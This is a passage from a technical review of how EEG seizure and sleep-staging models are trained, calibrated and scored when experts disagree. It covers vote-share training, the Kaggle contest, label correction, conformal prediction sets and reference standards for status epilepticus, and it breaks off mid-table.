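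The calibration column looks far more impressive than the other two, but it measures something different from calibration as defined earlier. For each class, the researchers sorted segments into five bins by vote share and counted how often a reader chose that class in each bin. They then fitted the curve

*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)] + *θ*,

where *x* is the vote share, *y* is how often the reader chooses the class, and *θ* describes the reader's tendency to over-call or under-call. The calibration index is the area between this curve and the diagonal, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A reader with *θ* = 1 would call a segment a seizure 73% of the time when half of the experts do, and would have an index of 32.

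The index therefore measures a reader's threshold. Suppose one reader says "seizure" for 30% of the segments with a 30% vote share, 70% of those with a 70% share, and so on. Another always sides with the majority and splits evenly on ties. Both have an index of zero, because the second reader's surplus of "seizure" answers on segments with a vote share above 50% cancels the shortage on segments below 50%.

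To calculate the index for SPaRCNet, the researchers had to turn its six probabilities into one decision. Picking the most probable class gave a poor index for "other", so they also allowed the second most probable class when the two probabilities were close. The cutoff for "close" depended on the pair of classes, which required 21 adjustable thresholds. They tried 10,000 random sets of thresholds on the training data and kept the set for which the model's agreement with the experts' majority was closest to the experts' own.

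The high percentages in the last column show that SPaRCNet, after this tuning, was less prone to over-calling or under-calling than most individual experts. This is useful, but we would expect it of a model that learned from a whole group, since individual thresholds partly cancel out. The percentages do not measure whether segments with an output of 0.7 for seizure are seizures 70% of the time.

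### A contest scored on vote shares

In 2024, the same research group released vote counts for 106,800 segments from 1,950 patients and ran a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The contest attracted 2,767 teams. Experts had labelled the middle ten seconds of each 50-second stretch of EEG, and could also see a ten-minute spectrogram. The hidden test segments came from other patients, and each had votes from at least ten experts.

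The contest scored models by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities *Q* are from the experts' vote shares *P*:

KL = Σ *P*(class) × ln[*P*(class) / *Q*(class)].

The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the vote shares exactly. For a segment with vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.04, while one that outputs 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 scores 0.50, although both give the highest probability to the class with the most votes. KL divergence equals the cross-entropy with the vote shares minus a constant that depends only on the votes, so training on vote shares optimises the contest score directly.

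The winning team scored 0.272 on the main part of the test set, and the fifth-placed team scored 0.276. A model would score 0.272 on a segment with a unanimous vote if it gave the right class a probability of 76%. No model could have scored zero on the whole test set, because vote shares from a limited panel vary by chance. With *N* votes spread over *K* plausible classes, even a model that knew the views of the whole pool of experts would score about (*K* − 1) / (2*N*), which is 0.1 for three classes and ten votes. Chance variation in the votes may therefore account for much of the winning score, and differences in the third decimal place mean little.

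Sun, Si and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage*, later used the contest data to build VIPEEGNet. It scored 0.2725 against the winner's 0.2723, with less than 3% as many adjustable parameters. They trained it in two stages. The first used all segments and weighted each by its number of votes, which amounts to treating every vote as a separate training example. The second used only the 39,946 segments with at least ten votes.

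The second stage also changed the mix of patterns. Seizures made up about 30% of the segments with few votes but only 1.5% of those with at least ten. The test segments all had at least ten votes too, so any benefit from the second stage could come from training on a mix closer to theirs as well as from more reliable labels. A model that has learned that seizures are rare will also give a doubtful segment a lower probability of seizure.

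A good KL score did not guarantee good decisions on every pattern. Among the segments with many votes, VIPEEGNet recognised 37% of those with a majority for lateralized rhythmic delta activity, while 54% of individual expert votes on these segments were for that pattern. A model can give a realistic probability to a pattern that often comes second in the vote and still seldom rank it first.

The contest and its successors show that models can predict vote shares fairly well, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels. Sun and colleagues compared network designs but did not train a version on majority labels. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, for instance, improved the test score from 0.301 to 0.255. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Approaches for Harmful Brain Activity Detection* (2024) found larger differences between designs, with scores ranging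 from 0.24 for a model that combined EEG with spectrograms to at least 0.58 for a small network that used the EEG alone. Some later work on the same data still treats the majority vote as the answer. *Wave2Word* (2026), which links EEG segments with text, describes it as the final label and the vote counts as a record of agreement.

### Majority labels and vote shares compared

To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers must train the same network on the same examples and change only the target. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, did this with 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by many people. They trained on 8,000 images, tested on the rest and repeated the main comparison ten times. One alternative they tested was label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all classes,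 without using the votes.

| Training target | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correlation between the model's entropy and the votes' entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Vote shares | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| One vote, drawn afresh in each pass through the data | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |

Training on vote shares cut the calibration error by almost three-quarters but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Training on single random votes gave nearly the same results, as the theory predicts. The last column shows how well a model identifies the images people disagreed on. Smoothing made models worse at this because it adds the same uncertainty to every image.

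Kohli found a similar pattern with pairs of sentences, for which 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.136. It also raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the votes' entropy from 0.49 to 0.64. With label smoothing, that correlation was between 0.45 and 0.49 at all five strengths tested. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.8% with vote shares, which could be due to chance.

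In Kohli's experiment, training on vote shares instead of majority labels raised the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.098 when it was measured against majority labels, which seems to contradict the other results. When measured against the votes, the error fell from 0.090 to 0.031. If 62% of people choose an answer and the model gives it 62%, the model matches the people but looks underconfident when the majority label counts as 100% correct. The sleep experiments below could have the same problem.

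Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases*, trained two sleep-staging networks on three sets of recordings. Five scorers had labelled each night in two of the sets, from 25 healthy volunteers and 55 patients with sleep apnoea. Six had labelled the third, from 70 women with disordered breathing. The researchers mixed the majority label with the vote shares:

target = (1 − *α*) × majority label + *α* × vote shares.

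If three of five scorers say "wake", one says N1 and one says N2, *α* = 0.5 gives a target of 0.8 for wake, 0.1 for N1 and 0.1 for N2. *α* was chosen separately for each network and dataset, and ranged from 0.5 to 1. Calibration error in the table is measured against the majority labels.

| Network and recordings | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: with votes | Calibration error: majority labels | Calibration error: with votes |
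|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, healthy | 76.9% | 80.2% | 0.163 | 0.016 |
| Smaller network, apnoea | 77.3% | 79.4% | 0.131 | 0.009 |
| Smaller network, six scorers | 69.6% | 75.8% | 0.096 | 0.190 |
| Larger network, healthy | 87.1% | 88.8% | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| Larger network, apnoea | 85.3% | 86.8% | 0.145 | 0.125 |
| Larger network, six scorers | 81.8% | 83.1% | 0.174 | 0.162 |

Training on all the votes raised accuracy in all six comparisons. For the smaller network, calibration error fell to nearly zero on two datasets and doubled on the third. On the apnoea recordings, label smoothing without any votes reached the same calibration error as training on the votes (0.009), so a low calibration error does not prove that a model has learned which epochs are ambiguous. Training on the votes still gave higher accuracy than smoothing on those recordings (79.4% against 77.5%), and its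 outputs were closer to the scorers' vote shares.

In the one case that got worse, the model became underconfident. Its top probability averaged 57%, but it matched the majority 76% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the choice of reference, as with the sentences. The rest may come from the votes, because two of the six scorers barely agreed with the consensus, with kappas of 0.11 and 0.12. Such low agreement between trained scorers could well reflect a fault in the data, such as labels misaligned with the recording. Two such scorers have little effect on a majority vote of six, but a model trained on vote shares learns that a third of the panel disagrees on almost everything. Soft labels are therefore only worth keeping if the votes are the scorers' real opinions of the stretch of signal they are matched to.

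Training on all the votes also does not correct errors that several readers share. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that neither averaging nor majority voting necessarily removes these errors, and that adding more examples does not help.

Training on the votes hardly changed the larger network's average confidence, which stayed above 99% with every kind of target. Fiorillo and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to the stage with the most votes. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network that had perfectly memorised the vote shares in the apnoea recordings would have an average confidence of about 87%. Soft labels do not guarantee realistic probabilities, so researchers need to check the outputs as well as the training method.

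One can also use the votes to adjust the probabilities of a finished model instead of retraining it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compared the two methods on three collections of text and found that adjustment achieved most of the possible improvement, while retraining on vote shares achieved only a further 3% to 5% of it. If this holds for EEG, a hospital with an existing model and a modest set of votes might not need to train a new model.

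None of these comparisons used seizures or seizure-like patterns. *Deep Learning for EEG Seizure Detection in Preterm Infants* (2021) recommends collecting labels from several annotators for future training data, but does not compare the two kinds of target. Sleep is the closest substitute because, like the EEG task, it involves gradual transitions and trained readers. Training on all the votes therefore seems likely to improve probabilities on the EEG task too, though by an unknown amount.

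### How many votes are enough?

With three votes, the standard error of a vote share of 0.6 is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 3), or 0.28. The table shows how the standard error falls as the panel grows, and how often all the votes would agree on a segment that divides the pool of experts 60 to 40.

| Votes on the segment | Standard error | Chance that all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9% |
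| 10 | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.11 | Under 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.07 | Practically zero |

So three votes are too few to tell whether a particular segment is ambiguous. Three votes, or even one, can still be useful for training because a model averages over many similar segments, and the chance errors partly cancel out.

Real networks can memorise the chance errors instead of averaging them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this by training on only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image and calculating the average penalty against the full vote shares, where lower is better. Soft labels, which keep the split of votes, gave a penalty of 0.586 with five votes per image, compared with 0.728 for majority labels based on all the votes.

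Drawing one of the five votes at random in each pass, instead of showing the same soft label every time, lowered the penalty further, to 0.560, and did better at all four panel sizes. A likely reason is that a network can't memorise a label that keeps changing. When the researchers drew from the full set of votes but kept each drawn vote for 50 passes, the penalty rose from 0.503 to 0.669. The differences between single votes and soft labels are small and come from only five training runs per setting. But drawing single votes takes no extra effort, and might suit EEG collections in which many segments have only a few votes.

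The number of votes needed also depends on what the model is for. In Kohli's experiment, ten votes per item gave 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 votes gave. Identifying which items divide people took 20 to 50 votes, because it depends on the less popular answers, which small panels often miss. If 10% of experts would choose a class, a panel of three will miss it 73% of the time and a panel of ten will miss it 35% of the time. Kohli expects the numbers to differ between tasks. EEG labels could need more votes, because they have six classes and the sentence task in Kohli's experiment had three.

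The ten-vote minimum for SPaRCNet's best labels came from earlier work on how many experts are needed for a stable consensus. It also seems adequate for training on vote shares, but it is low for ranking individual segments by how disputed they are.

If most segments have few votes but each expert has labelled many segments, a model can instead learn how each expert tends to label. *Labeler-hot Detection of EEG Epileptic Transients* (2019) tried this with 30 one-hour recordings from infants with tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease that often causes epilepsy. During training, each label came with a code identifying the expert who gave it. For a new recording, the model could predict each expert's label and average the predictions, which in effect estimates a vote share.

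This works less well with sparse data. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trained separate models for separate annotators on several text datasets. The approach did best where each annotator had contributed many labels. It did worse on a dataset with 670 annotators who each saw only part of the material, and on one with three annotators. The EEG panel of 20 experts, each with at least a thousand labelled segments, looks more like the datasets where the approach did best.

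### Correcting the labels instead

Most recordings have labels from only one reader, so there is no set of votes to train on. Several methods try to find and correct that reader's mistakes during training. *BUNDL* (Shama and Venkataraman, 2024) describes a Bayesian method for seizure detection. It treats the true label of each one-second window as unknown and the clinician's label as evidence that may be wrong.

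The network first learns from windows well inside or well outside a marked seizure, where the label is most likely to be right. After that, it predicts each window 20 times with some of its connections randomly switched off. Let *f* be the average predicted probability of a seizure and *z* the average entropy of the predictions in bits. For a window with the label "seizure", the new training target is

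target = (1 − *z*) × 1 + *z* × *f*.

If the network is completely unsure, with *f* = 0.5 and *z* = 1, the target drops from 1 to 0.5. If all 20 predictions are 0.1, *z* is 0.47 and the target is 0.58. The target is higher in the second case, even though the network disagrees more strongly with the clinician, because the method treats low entropy as a sign that the clinician's label is reliable. The target for a labelled seizure can't fall below about 0.38, so the method mostly makes doubtful labels less certain and can't fully reverse wrong ones.

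In the version for real recordings, Shama and Venkataraman assumed that clinicians mark seizures too generously, and left the "no seizure" labels almost unchanged. They tested this version on two public collections, one from Temple University Hospital and one from Boston Children's Hospital.

| | Temple: ordinary training | Temple: BUNDL | Boston: ordinary training | Boston: BUNDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
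| False alarms, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Seizures detected | 79% | 74% | 63% | 58% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

BUNDL produced fewer false alarms but also missed more seizures, and the area under the ROC curve did not change. A stricter cut-off on the ordinary model might have had much the same effect. The results were also scored against the clinicians' labels, which BUNDL is designed to treat as faulty, so some of the "missed" seizures may not have been seizures. In simulated EEG, where the true labels were known, BUNDL reduced false alarms when the training labels marked seizures as longer than they were. But every simulated seizure had an exact start and end, which real seizures often lack.

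Salari and Kshirsagar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification*, used a language model to check sleep labels. They trained a small staging network on recordings from 78 healthy people and selected the roughly 3% of training epochs where its confidence was below 50%. For each one, they gave the language model the strength of five frequency bands, the neighbouring stages, the network's prediction and the scoring rules, and it classified the human label as "reliable" or "suspicious". They then deleted the suspicious epochs, 1.4% of the training data, and trained the network again. Despite the paper's title, the method does not correct any labels.

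Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.6%. When the researchers sent every epoch with a confidence below 70% to the language model, it flagged 5.8% of the training data. After they deleted the flagged epochs, accuracy fell to 80.5%, lower than with no filtering. They did not test deleting all the low-confidence epochs, so we can't tell how much the language model's judgment contributed. They report accuracy but not calibration.

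The pattern of deletions is a reason for caution. The language model flagged 96% of the REM epochs it reviewed as suspicious, but only 0.1% of the N3 epochs. The slow waves of N3 are visible in the frequency bands. Scorers recognise REM sleep partly by eye movements and slack muscles, and the language model had no information about either, so it may have rejected many correct labels.

Such methods can also erase real ambiguity, which is an even bigger concern. A well-trained network will have low confidence on an epoch halfway between wakefulness and N1, and the epoch's features will not fit either stage neatly, so it looks just like a labelling mistake. If the filter removes such epochs, the network trains mostly on clear examples and has less opportunity to learn when a probability near 50% is right. Salari and Kshirsagar acknowledge that the filter may have removed some ambiguous N1 epochs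 with acceptable labels. With only one scorer per recording, they could not determine how many deleted labels were wrong.

Methods that build a cleaner consensus from several scorers can have the same effect. In *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026) used two of the sleep datasets from the comparison above. They trained a separate model to imitate each of the five scorers, and gave a scorer's labels for a sleep stage more weight if that scorer's model could reproduce them well. With these labels, the accuracy of their best classifier rose from 85.0% to 86.1% on the healthy sleepers. But they tested each classifier against its own version of the labels, and labels chosen partly because a model can predict them are easier to predict.

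The improvement did not extend to N1, where the F1-score fell from 34% to 32%. This score combines the share of N1 epochs found with the share of N1 predictions that are right. All five scorers had agreed on only 12% of N1 epochs, compared with 59% of epochs overall, so a cleaner label is most likely to hide real disagreement between scorers at this stage.

Recordings with five scorers could also be used to test label correction fairly. Researchers could give a method one scorer's labels and compare the ones it flags as suspicious with the other four scorers' choices. If the four agree on a different stage, the original label is probably a mistake. If they are divided, the epoch is ambiguous, and the vote shares would be a better training target than a corrected label or no label.

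## What should calibration be checked against when experts disagree?

Suppose a test set contains 100 segments, and 60% of experts call each one a seizure, so every majority label is "seizure". A model that gives each segment a probability of 0.6 has a calibration error of 0.4 against the majority labels and zero against the votes. For a model that gives each segment a probability of 1.0, the two errors are reversed. Researchers therefore have to decide what a model's probabilities should match before they can judge whether those probabilities are realistic.

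### The argument against majority labels

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that majority labels are the wrong reference when people genuinely disagree. They imagine an "oracle" that outputs the exact share of people who chose each label. No model could better predict how people will answer, so any reasonable measure should rate it as perfectly calibrated. But when they measured calibration against majority labels on about 1,500 sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people, the oracle had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary language model.

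The oracle's top class always wins the vote, so its calibration error equals the average share of people who chose a different class, which is 25% here. That share is unusually high because the dataset contains only sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The oracle's error would be lower on an ordinary mix of cases.

Baan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With a constant of 2 and two classes, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. The correction cut the language model's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between the model's predictions and the vote shares, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Dividing by one constant makes every prediction less confident, even where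 people agree, so the model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* fitted a more flexible adjustment than a single constant to annotators' vote shares, and the adjustment rarely changed which label was most probable. This kind of adjustment has 12 parameters for three classes and would have 42 for the six EEG classes, so fitting it would take more data than fitting a single constant.

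A model can match the votes on average without matching them on any one segment. If half the segments have a vote share of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, a model that always outputs 0.6 is calibrated but differs from the vote share by 0.3 on every segment. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) defines a measure for each kind of match. The measure for the average match is the calibration error against labels drawn at random from the votes, one per item, averaged over 100 such draws. The measure for the individual match is the gap between the model's top probability and the share of annotators who chose that class.

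Baan and colleagues prefer to compare individual items, but this requires many votes per item. If the pool of experts is split 60 to 40 on a segment and only ten votes are sampled, chance alone would make even a perfect model appear wrong by 0.12 on average. Matching averages across segments is more practical for EEG collections with about ten votes per segment, because chance errors in the votes largely cancel out.

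Another option is to compare each prediction with every annotator's label. *Multi-Rater Calibrated Segmentation Models* (Riera-Marín, García López and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images in which several experts have outlined the same structure. However, its model outputs the probability that a *majority* of annotators would mark a point, rather than the proportion who would. If 60% of annotators would mark a point, the correct output for a panel of nine is 0.73, which would still show an error of 0.13 against the individual labels.

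### Opinion and outcome

An obvious objection to Baan and colleagues is that vote shares only record opinions, while whether a patient is having a seizure is a matter of fact. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies the definition of calibration to the votes. A vote share of 0.6 is calibrated only if the chosen answer is correct in 60% of such cases, which voting does not ensure.

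Suppose later evidence shows that 90 of the 100 segments in the opening example were seizures. The table gives the calibration error of three models against each reference.

| Model's probability of seizure | Against majority labels | Against votes | Against later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If only 30 of the segments had been seizures, the last column would be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and the model that matches the votes would be the best of the three.

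*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* also assumes that each case has a true label, which annotators report with errors. Its analysis further assumes that, given the true label, an annotator's error rates do not depend on the model's score. The second assumption is doubtful for EEG, because both readers and models are more likely to miss faint seizures.

Later evidence, such as a test result or the patient's outcome, is the best reference for a treatment decision, but it is rarely available. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, note that finding a patient's actual condition usually requires invasive and expensive tests. An outcome also describes the patient rather than a particular ten seconds of EEG, and treatment can change it. For patterns halfway between periodic discharges and seizures, there may be no true label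 to find.

Vote shares are the right reference for predicting what another neurologist will say, provided the panel resembles the neurologists whose answers are being predicted. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that votes from one population are not universally correct and may combine several groups. For example, a share of 0.6 could come from a panel in which 90% of a lenient half and 30% of a strict half say "seizure". SPaRCNet's calibration index also used vote shares, but to check the model's decisions instead of its probabilities.

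Majority labels suit someone who wants to predict a panel's decision, though the result then depends on the panel's size. For seizure-like patterns, vote shares seem the best default. Researchers who have the votes can easily report calibration error against majority labels too, so that readers can see how much the choice changes it.

### What have tests of seizure detectors used?

Three studies measured the calibration of seizure detectors, all against a single yes-or-no label per segment. *Calibration of Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms* (Borovac, Runarsson and colleagues, 2022) tested a small network on 16-second segments from newborns and adults. Adding Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, reduced the calibration error from 4.9% to 1.1% for newborns and from 4.0% to 2.1% for adults.

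Three experts labelled the newborns' recordings, but Borovac and colleagues kept only the segments on which all three agreed. The majority label and the vote share are identical on those segments, so calibration can be checked against either with the same result. The result does not show how realistic the detector's probabilities are on disputed segments.

A follow-up by Borovac, Agustsson and colleagues, in *Calibration Methods for Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms*, compared four methods:

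- Temperature scaling takes its constant from recordings that the network did not train on.
- The ensemble averages the outputs of ten networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout works as in the earlier study.
- Mixup trains the network on blends of two segments. A blend of 70% seizure and 30% non-seizure gets the label 0.7.

| Calibration error | Adults | Newborns |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.6% | 8.8% |
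| Temperature scaling | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Ensemble | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Mixup | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The ensemble did best for adults and mixup did best for newborns. Temperature scaling made the adult detector underconfident, possibly because its constant came from a different group of patients. Mixup produces labels between 0 and 1, but they come from blending the signals, so they don't show which segments experts disagree on.

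This time, Borovac and colleagues do not state how they combined the three experts' labels for newborns. They list about 11% fewer non-seizure segments than the recording time would yield, so they may again have left out stretches where the experts disagreed.

The calibration errors were also measured on test segments that overrepresent seizures. Seizure segments overlapped by 12 seconds and non-seizure segments did not overlap, so seizures made up 17% of the adult test segments but only 6% of the recording time. If segments given a 70% probability of seizure contain one 70% of the time in the test, they would contain one only about 43% of the time in the full recordings.

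Borovac and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately for seizures and non-seizures. On this measure, mixup's calibration error for newborns was 7.6%, compared with 1.8% without the split. But splitting segments by their true label makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model gives 100 segments a seizure probability of 0.7 each and 70 of them are seizures, it is perfectly calibrated, yet it looks underconfident on the 70 seizures, where its answer is always right, and overconfident on the other 30, where it is always wrong. A fairer check would group segments by the model's predicted probability of seizure and compare that probability with how often seizures occur in each group.

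In *An integrated calibration–uncertainty framework for improving the reliability of deep learning models*, Seoni, Molinari and colleagues (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout to try to produce probabilities that match the labels. They also wanted wrong answers to have higher entropy than right ones, so that a clinician could review the doubtful segments. They tried seven dropout rates, which set how much of the network is switched off.

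A rate of 0.3 gave the lowest calibration error (0.042), while 0.01 best separated right answers from wrong ones. Seoni and colleagues combined the two goals in one score, with weights of 0.4 for calibration and 0.6 for separation. A rate of 0.1 scored best, with a calibration error of 0.061. The best rate would have been 0.05 with equal weights and 0.2 with the two weights swapped.

At a rate of 0.1, the network was 91.7% accurate on all test segments and 99.6% accurate on the 74% it was most certain about. There were only 314 test segments, each four seconds long, so 99.6% means one error in about 232. The segments came from two sets of recordings, which, according to the database's documentation, are of the same girl at different ages.

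Seoni and colleagues used the database's single set of expert annotations as labels. They included only segments that lay entirely within a marked seizure or at least 30 seconds away from one. This removes the gradual seizure beginnings and endings on which experts often disagree, so the test can't show whether the method recognises real ambiguity.

### Sets of possible labels

A model can also express doubt by naming several possible labels. Conformal prediction chooses such sets so that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate, 1 − α. The standard procedure has four steps:

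1. Set aside *n* labelled segments that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, note the probability that the model gave to its label.
3. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest. The one in position α(*n* + 1), rounded down, becomes the cut-off. With 99 segments and α = 0.1, it is the tenth lowest.
4. For a new segment, include every class whose probability is at least as high as the cut-off.

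If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives a segment 0.55 for seizure, 0.35 for lateralized periodic discharges and 0.10 for "other", the set contains the first two labels. If the new segment comes from the same source as the 99 segments, the probability the model gives its label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off, so the set contains the label at least 90% of the time.

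This coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger. But the guarantee is an average over all segments, so coverage could be 95% for common patterns and 50% for a rare one. It also applies only to the kind of label used for calibration. With majority labels, the set will usually contain the majority's choice. If experts split 60%, 30% and 10% on a segment, a set with only the top label satisfies this, although 40% of the experts chose something else.

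Stutz and colleagues studied 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible in each case, and the researchers converted these rankings into a share for each condition. When they calibrated the model's prediction sets to contain the condition with the largest share 73% of the time, the sets covered only 62% of the experts' opinions, weighted by those shares.

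An alternative, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on labels drawn at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. With ten draws per case, the prediction sets covered 73% of the experts' opinions, as intended. The average set grew from 2.7 conditions to 4.6.

Drawing one label per case preserves the full coverage guarantee of 1 − α, but the cut-off then depends on which labels happen to be drawn. Drawing several labels per case makes the cut-off more stable but lowers the proven guarantee to 1 − 2α, because ten labels for the same case are not equivalent to ten separate cases. For a target of 73%, the proven guarantee is then only 46%, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to the target. Stutz and colleagues can recover almost the full guarantee by setting aside a further group of labelled cases.

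Later papers offer other ways around the weaker guarantee:

- *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) includes a label if any one of the draws would include it. This restores 1 − α without extra data, but the sets can only get larger.
- *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the ranking with a different statistic, the e-value, which keeps its guarantee when averaged over several labels.
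- *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) builds on related work by Stutz and colleagues that gives a range of plausible vote shares instead of a set of labels. For an EEG segment, the result might be that between 50% and 70% of experts would say "seizure".

All these guarantees apply to the labels experts would give. If most experts miss a certain kind of seizure, a prediction set can include the labels they would give and still leave out the correct one.

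The requirement that new cases come from the same source is hard to meet for EEG, because patients differ so much. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of conformal prediction on EEG events with six possible labels. On new patients, all four fell well short of their target.

When they instead mixed all segments and divided them at random, the standard version covered 53% against a target of 80%. A version that calibrates on the most similar segments reached 87%. The standard version should reach 80% on average after a random split, and differences between patients can't explain the shortfall, so the researchers may have made a mistake in applying or evaluating the method. They also used one label per segment, so the experiment did not measure coverage of the experts' votes.

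### Sending doubtful segments to a reader

Suppose a model gives a segment a probability of 0.55 for seizure and 0.45 for periodic discharges, and a hospital sends every segment with a top probability below 0.8 to a neurologist. The two probabilities may be close because the training data contained few examples of a pattern that experts easily recognise, in which case one neurologist can classify the segment.

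But the discharges may recur about 2.5 times per second, at the limit for a seizure, and divide experts 60 to 40 in favour of "seizure". If the neurologist says "seizure", there is still a 40% chance that a colleague would disagree. The referral has replaced a realistic statement of doubt with one person's opinion, and anyone who sees only the final label won't know that the segment was disputed.

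Tests of referral usually measure accuracy on the segments that the model keeps. In Seoni and colleagues' test, the model sent about 82 of the 314 segments to a clinician. If the clinician always matched the reference labels, overall accuracy would be 99.7%. If the clinician matched them on 80% of the referred segments, it would be about 94%, not far above the 91.7% that the model achieved alone. Borovac and colleagues cite an earlier detector that could reach 99% accuracy if an expert reviewed the least certain 40% of the data, but that figure also depends on how reliable the expert is.

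Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2023), in *aSAGA*, studied referring uncertain sleep-staging predictions to a human scorer. On recordings from 56 people with sleep apnoea, their model agreed with the majority of five scorers on 82% of epochs. The 40% of epochs with the most uncertain predictions contained over 80% of the disagreements. A scorer who reviewed those epochs would have to check two-fifths of the night, and the model would disagree with the majority on at most about 6% of the rest.

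They also used the ten-scorer recordings from the Sleep Revolution project to check whether the model is uncertain about the epochs on which human scorers disagree. They called an epoch a "gray area" if 1 − Σ*p*² exceeded 0.6, where *p* is each stage's share of the scorers' votes or, for the model, its predicted probability. The median share of gray areas per recording was 2.4% for the scorers and 10.3% for the model. The model's gray areas included 61% of the scorers' gray areas that at least one scorer had marked as uncertain, and 54% of those that no scorer had marked.

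So the model flagged about four times as many epochs as the scorers' votes did, but still missed around two-fifths of the epochs the votes flagged. The definition of a gray area is also strict. When ten scorers split evenly between two stages, the measure is only 0.5, so an epoch can't count as a gray area unless at least three stages get votes. The scorers also all corrected the same automatic scoring, which probably increased their agreement.

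A second reader is less likely to settle doubts about stage N1 than about any other sleep stage. In the two datasets that Hoseini and colleagues used, 45% of N1 epochs in healthy sleepers and 47% in people with sleep apnoea had agreement from only three of the five scorers. A sixth scorer could easily side with the other two. Stutz and colleagues call disagreement "irresolvable" when more annotations are unlikely to reduce it.

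Ideally, the model's output would separate knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty. A hospital could then send segments with high knowledge uncertainty to a reader and look for more evidence when data uncertainty is high. The entropy decomposition is meant to separate the two, but it worked poorly on EEG. A similar problem occurs in sleep recordings, where *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) found that disagreement between models, which normally counts as knowledge uncertainty, also rises in epochs on which human scorers disagree.

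A hospital can still handle the two cases differently even if it can't reliably tell them apart in advance. The neurologist who reviews a referred segment could see the minutes before and after it, along with any video, which may contain the missing evidence. If the pattern is still borderline, the neurologist could report it as borderline and include the estimated split among experts. The treating doctor could then weigh the harm of an unnecessary drug against that of an untreated seizure.

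## How can a model be scored when the correct answer is disputed?

Researchers score a model against a reference standard, the answer they count as correct for each recording. For EEGs, this is usually the majority opinion of a few experts. If different experts would have produced a different majority, the model's score depends partly on which experts the researchers asked.

### One algorithm and seven readers

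A study from August 2026, *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, measured how large this effect can be. Electrographic status epilepticus is an emergency in which seizure activity on the EEG lasts at least ten continuous minutes or fills at least a fifth of any hour. Missing a case can lead to brain injury, and a false alarm to harmful treatment.

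The researchers gathered 604 EEGs from adults in emergency departments, intensive care units and ordinary wards at three American hospital systems. Staff had recorded them at the bedside with a ten-electrode headband made by Ceribell. Five experts read all 604 EEGs and two more read 382 of them, without clinical information. Ceribell's algorithm, Clarity, analysed the same recordings.

A majority of the available readers found status epilepticus in only eight EEGs, and in four of those the majority was at most 60%. The published percentages imply that the strictest reader found the condition in one EEG and the most lenient in about 91.

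The researchers then scored the readers and the algorithm under several schemes. Sensitivity is the share of positive EEGs that a reader or the algorithm detects, and specificity is the share of negative EEGs left unflagged. Where a scheme gives several values, the table shows the median.

| Reference standard | Positive EEGs | Readers' sensitivity | Readers' specificity | Algorithm's sensitivity | Algorithm's specificity |
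|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all readers | 8 | 75% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 93.9% |
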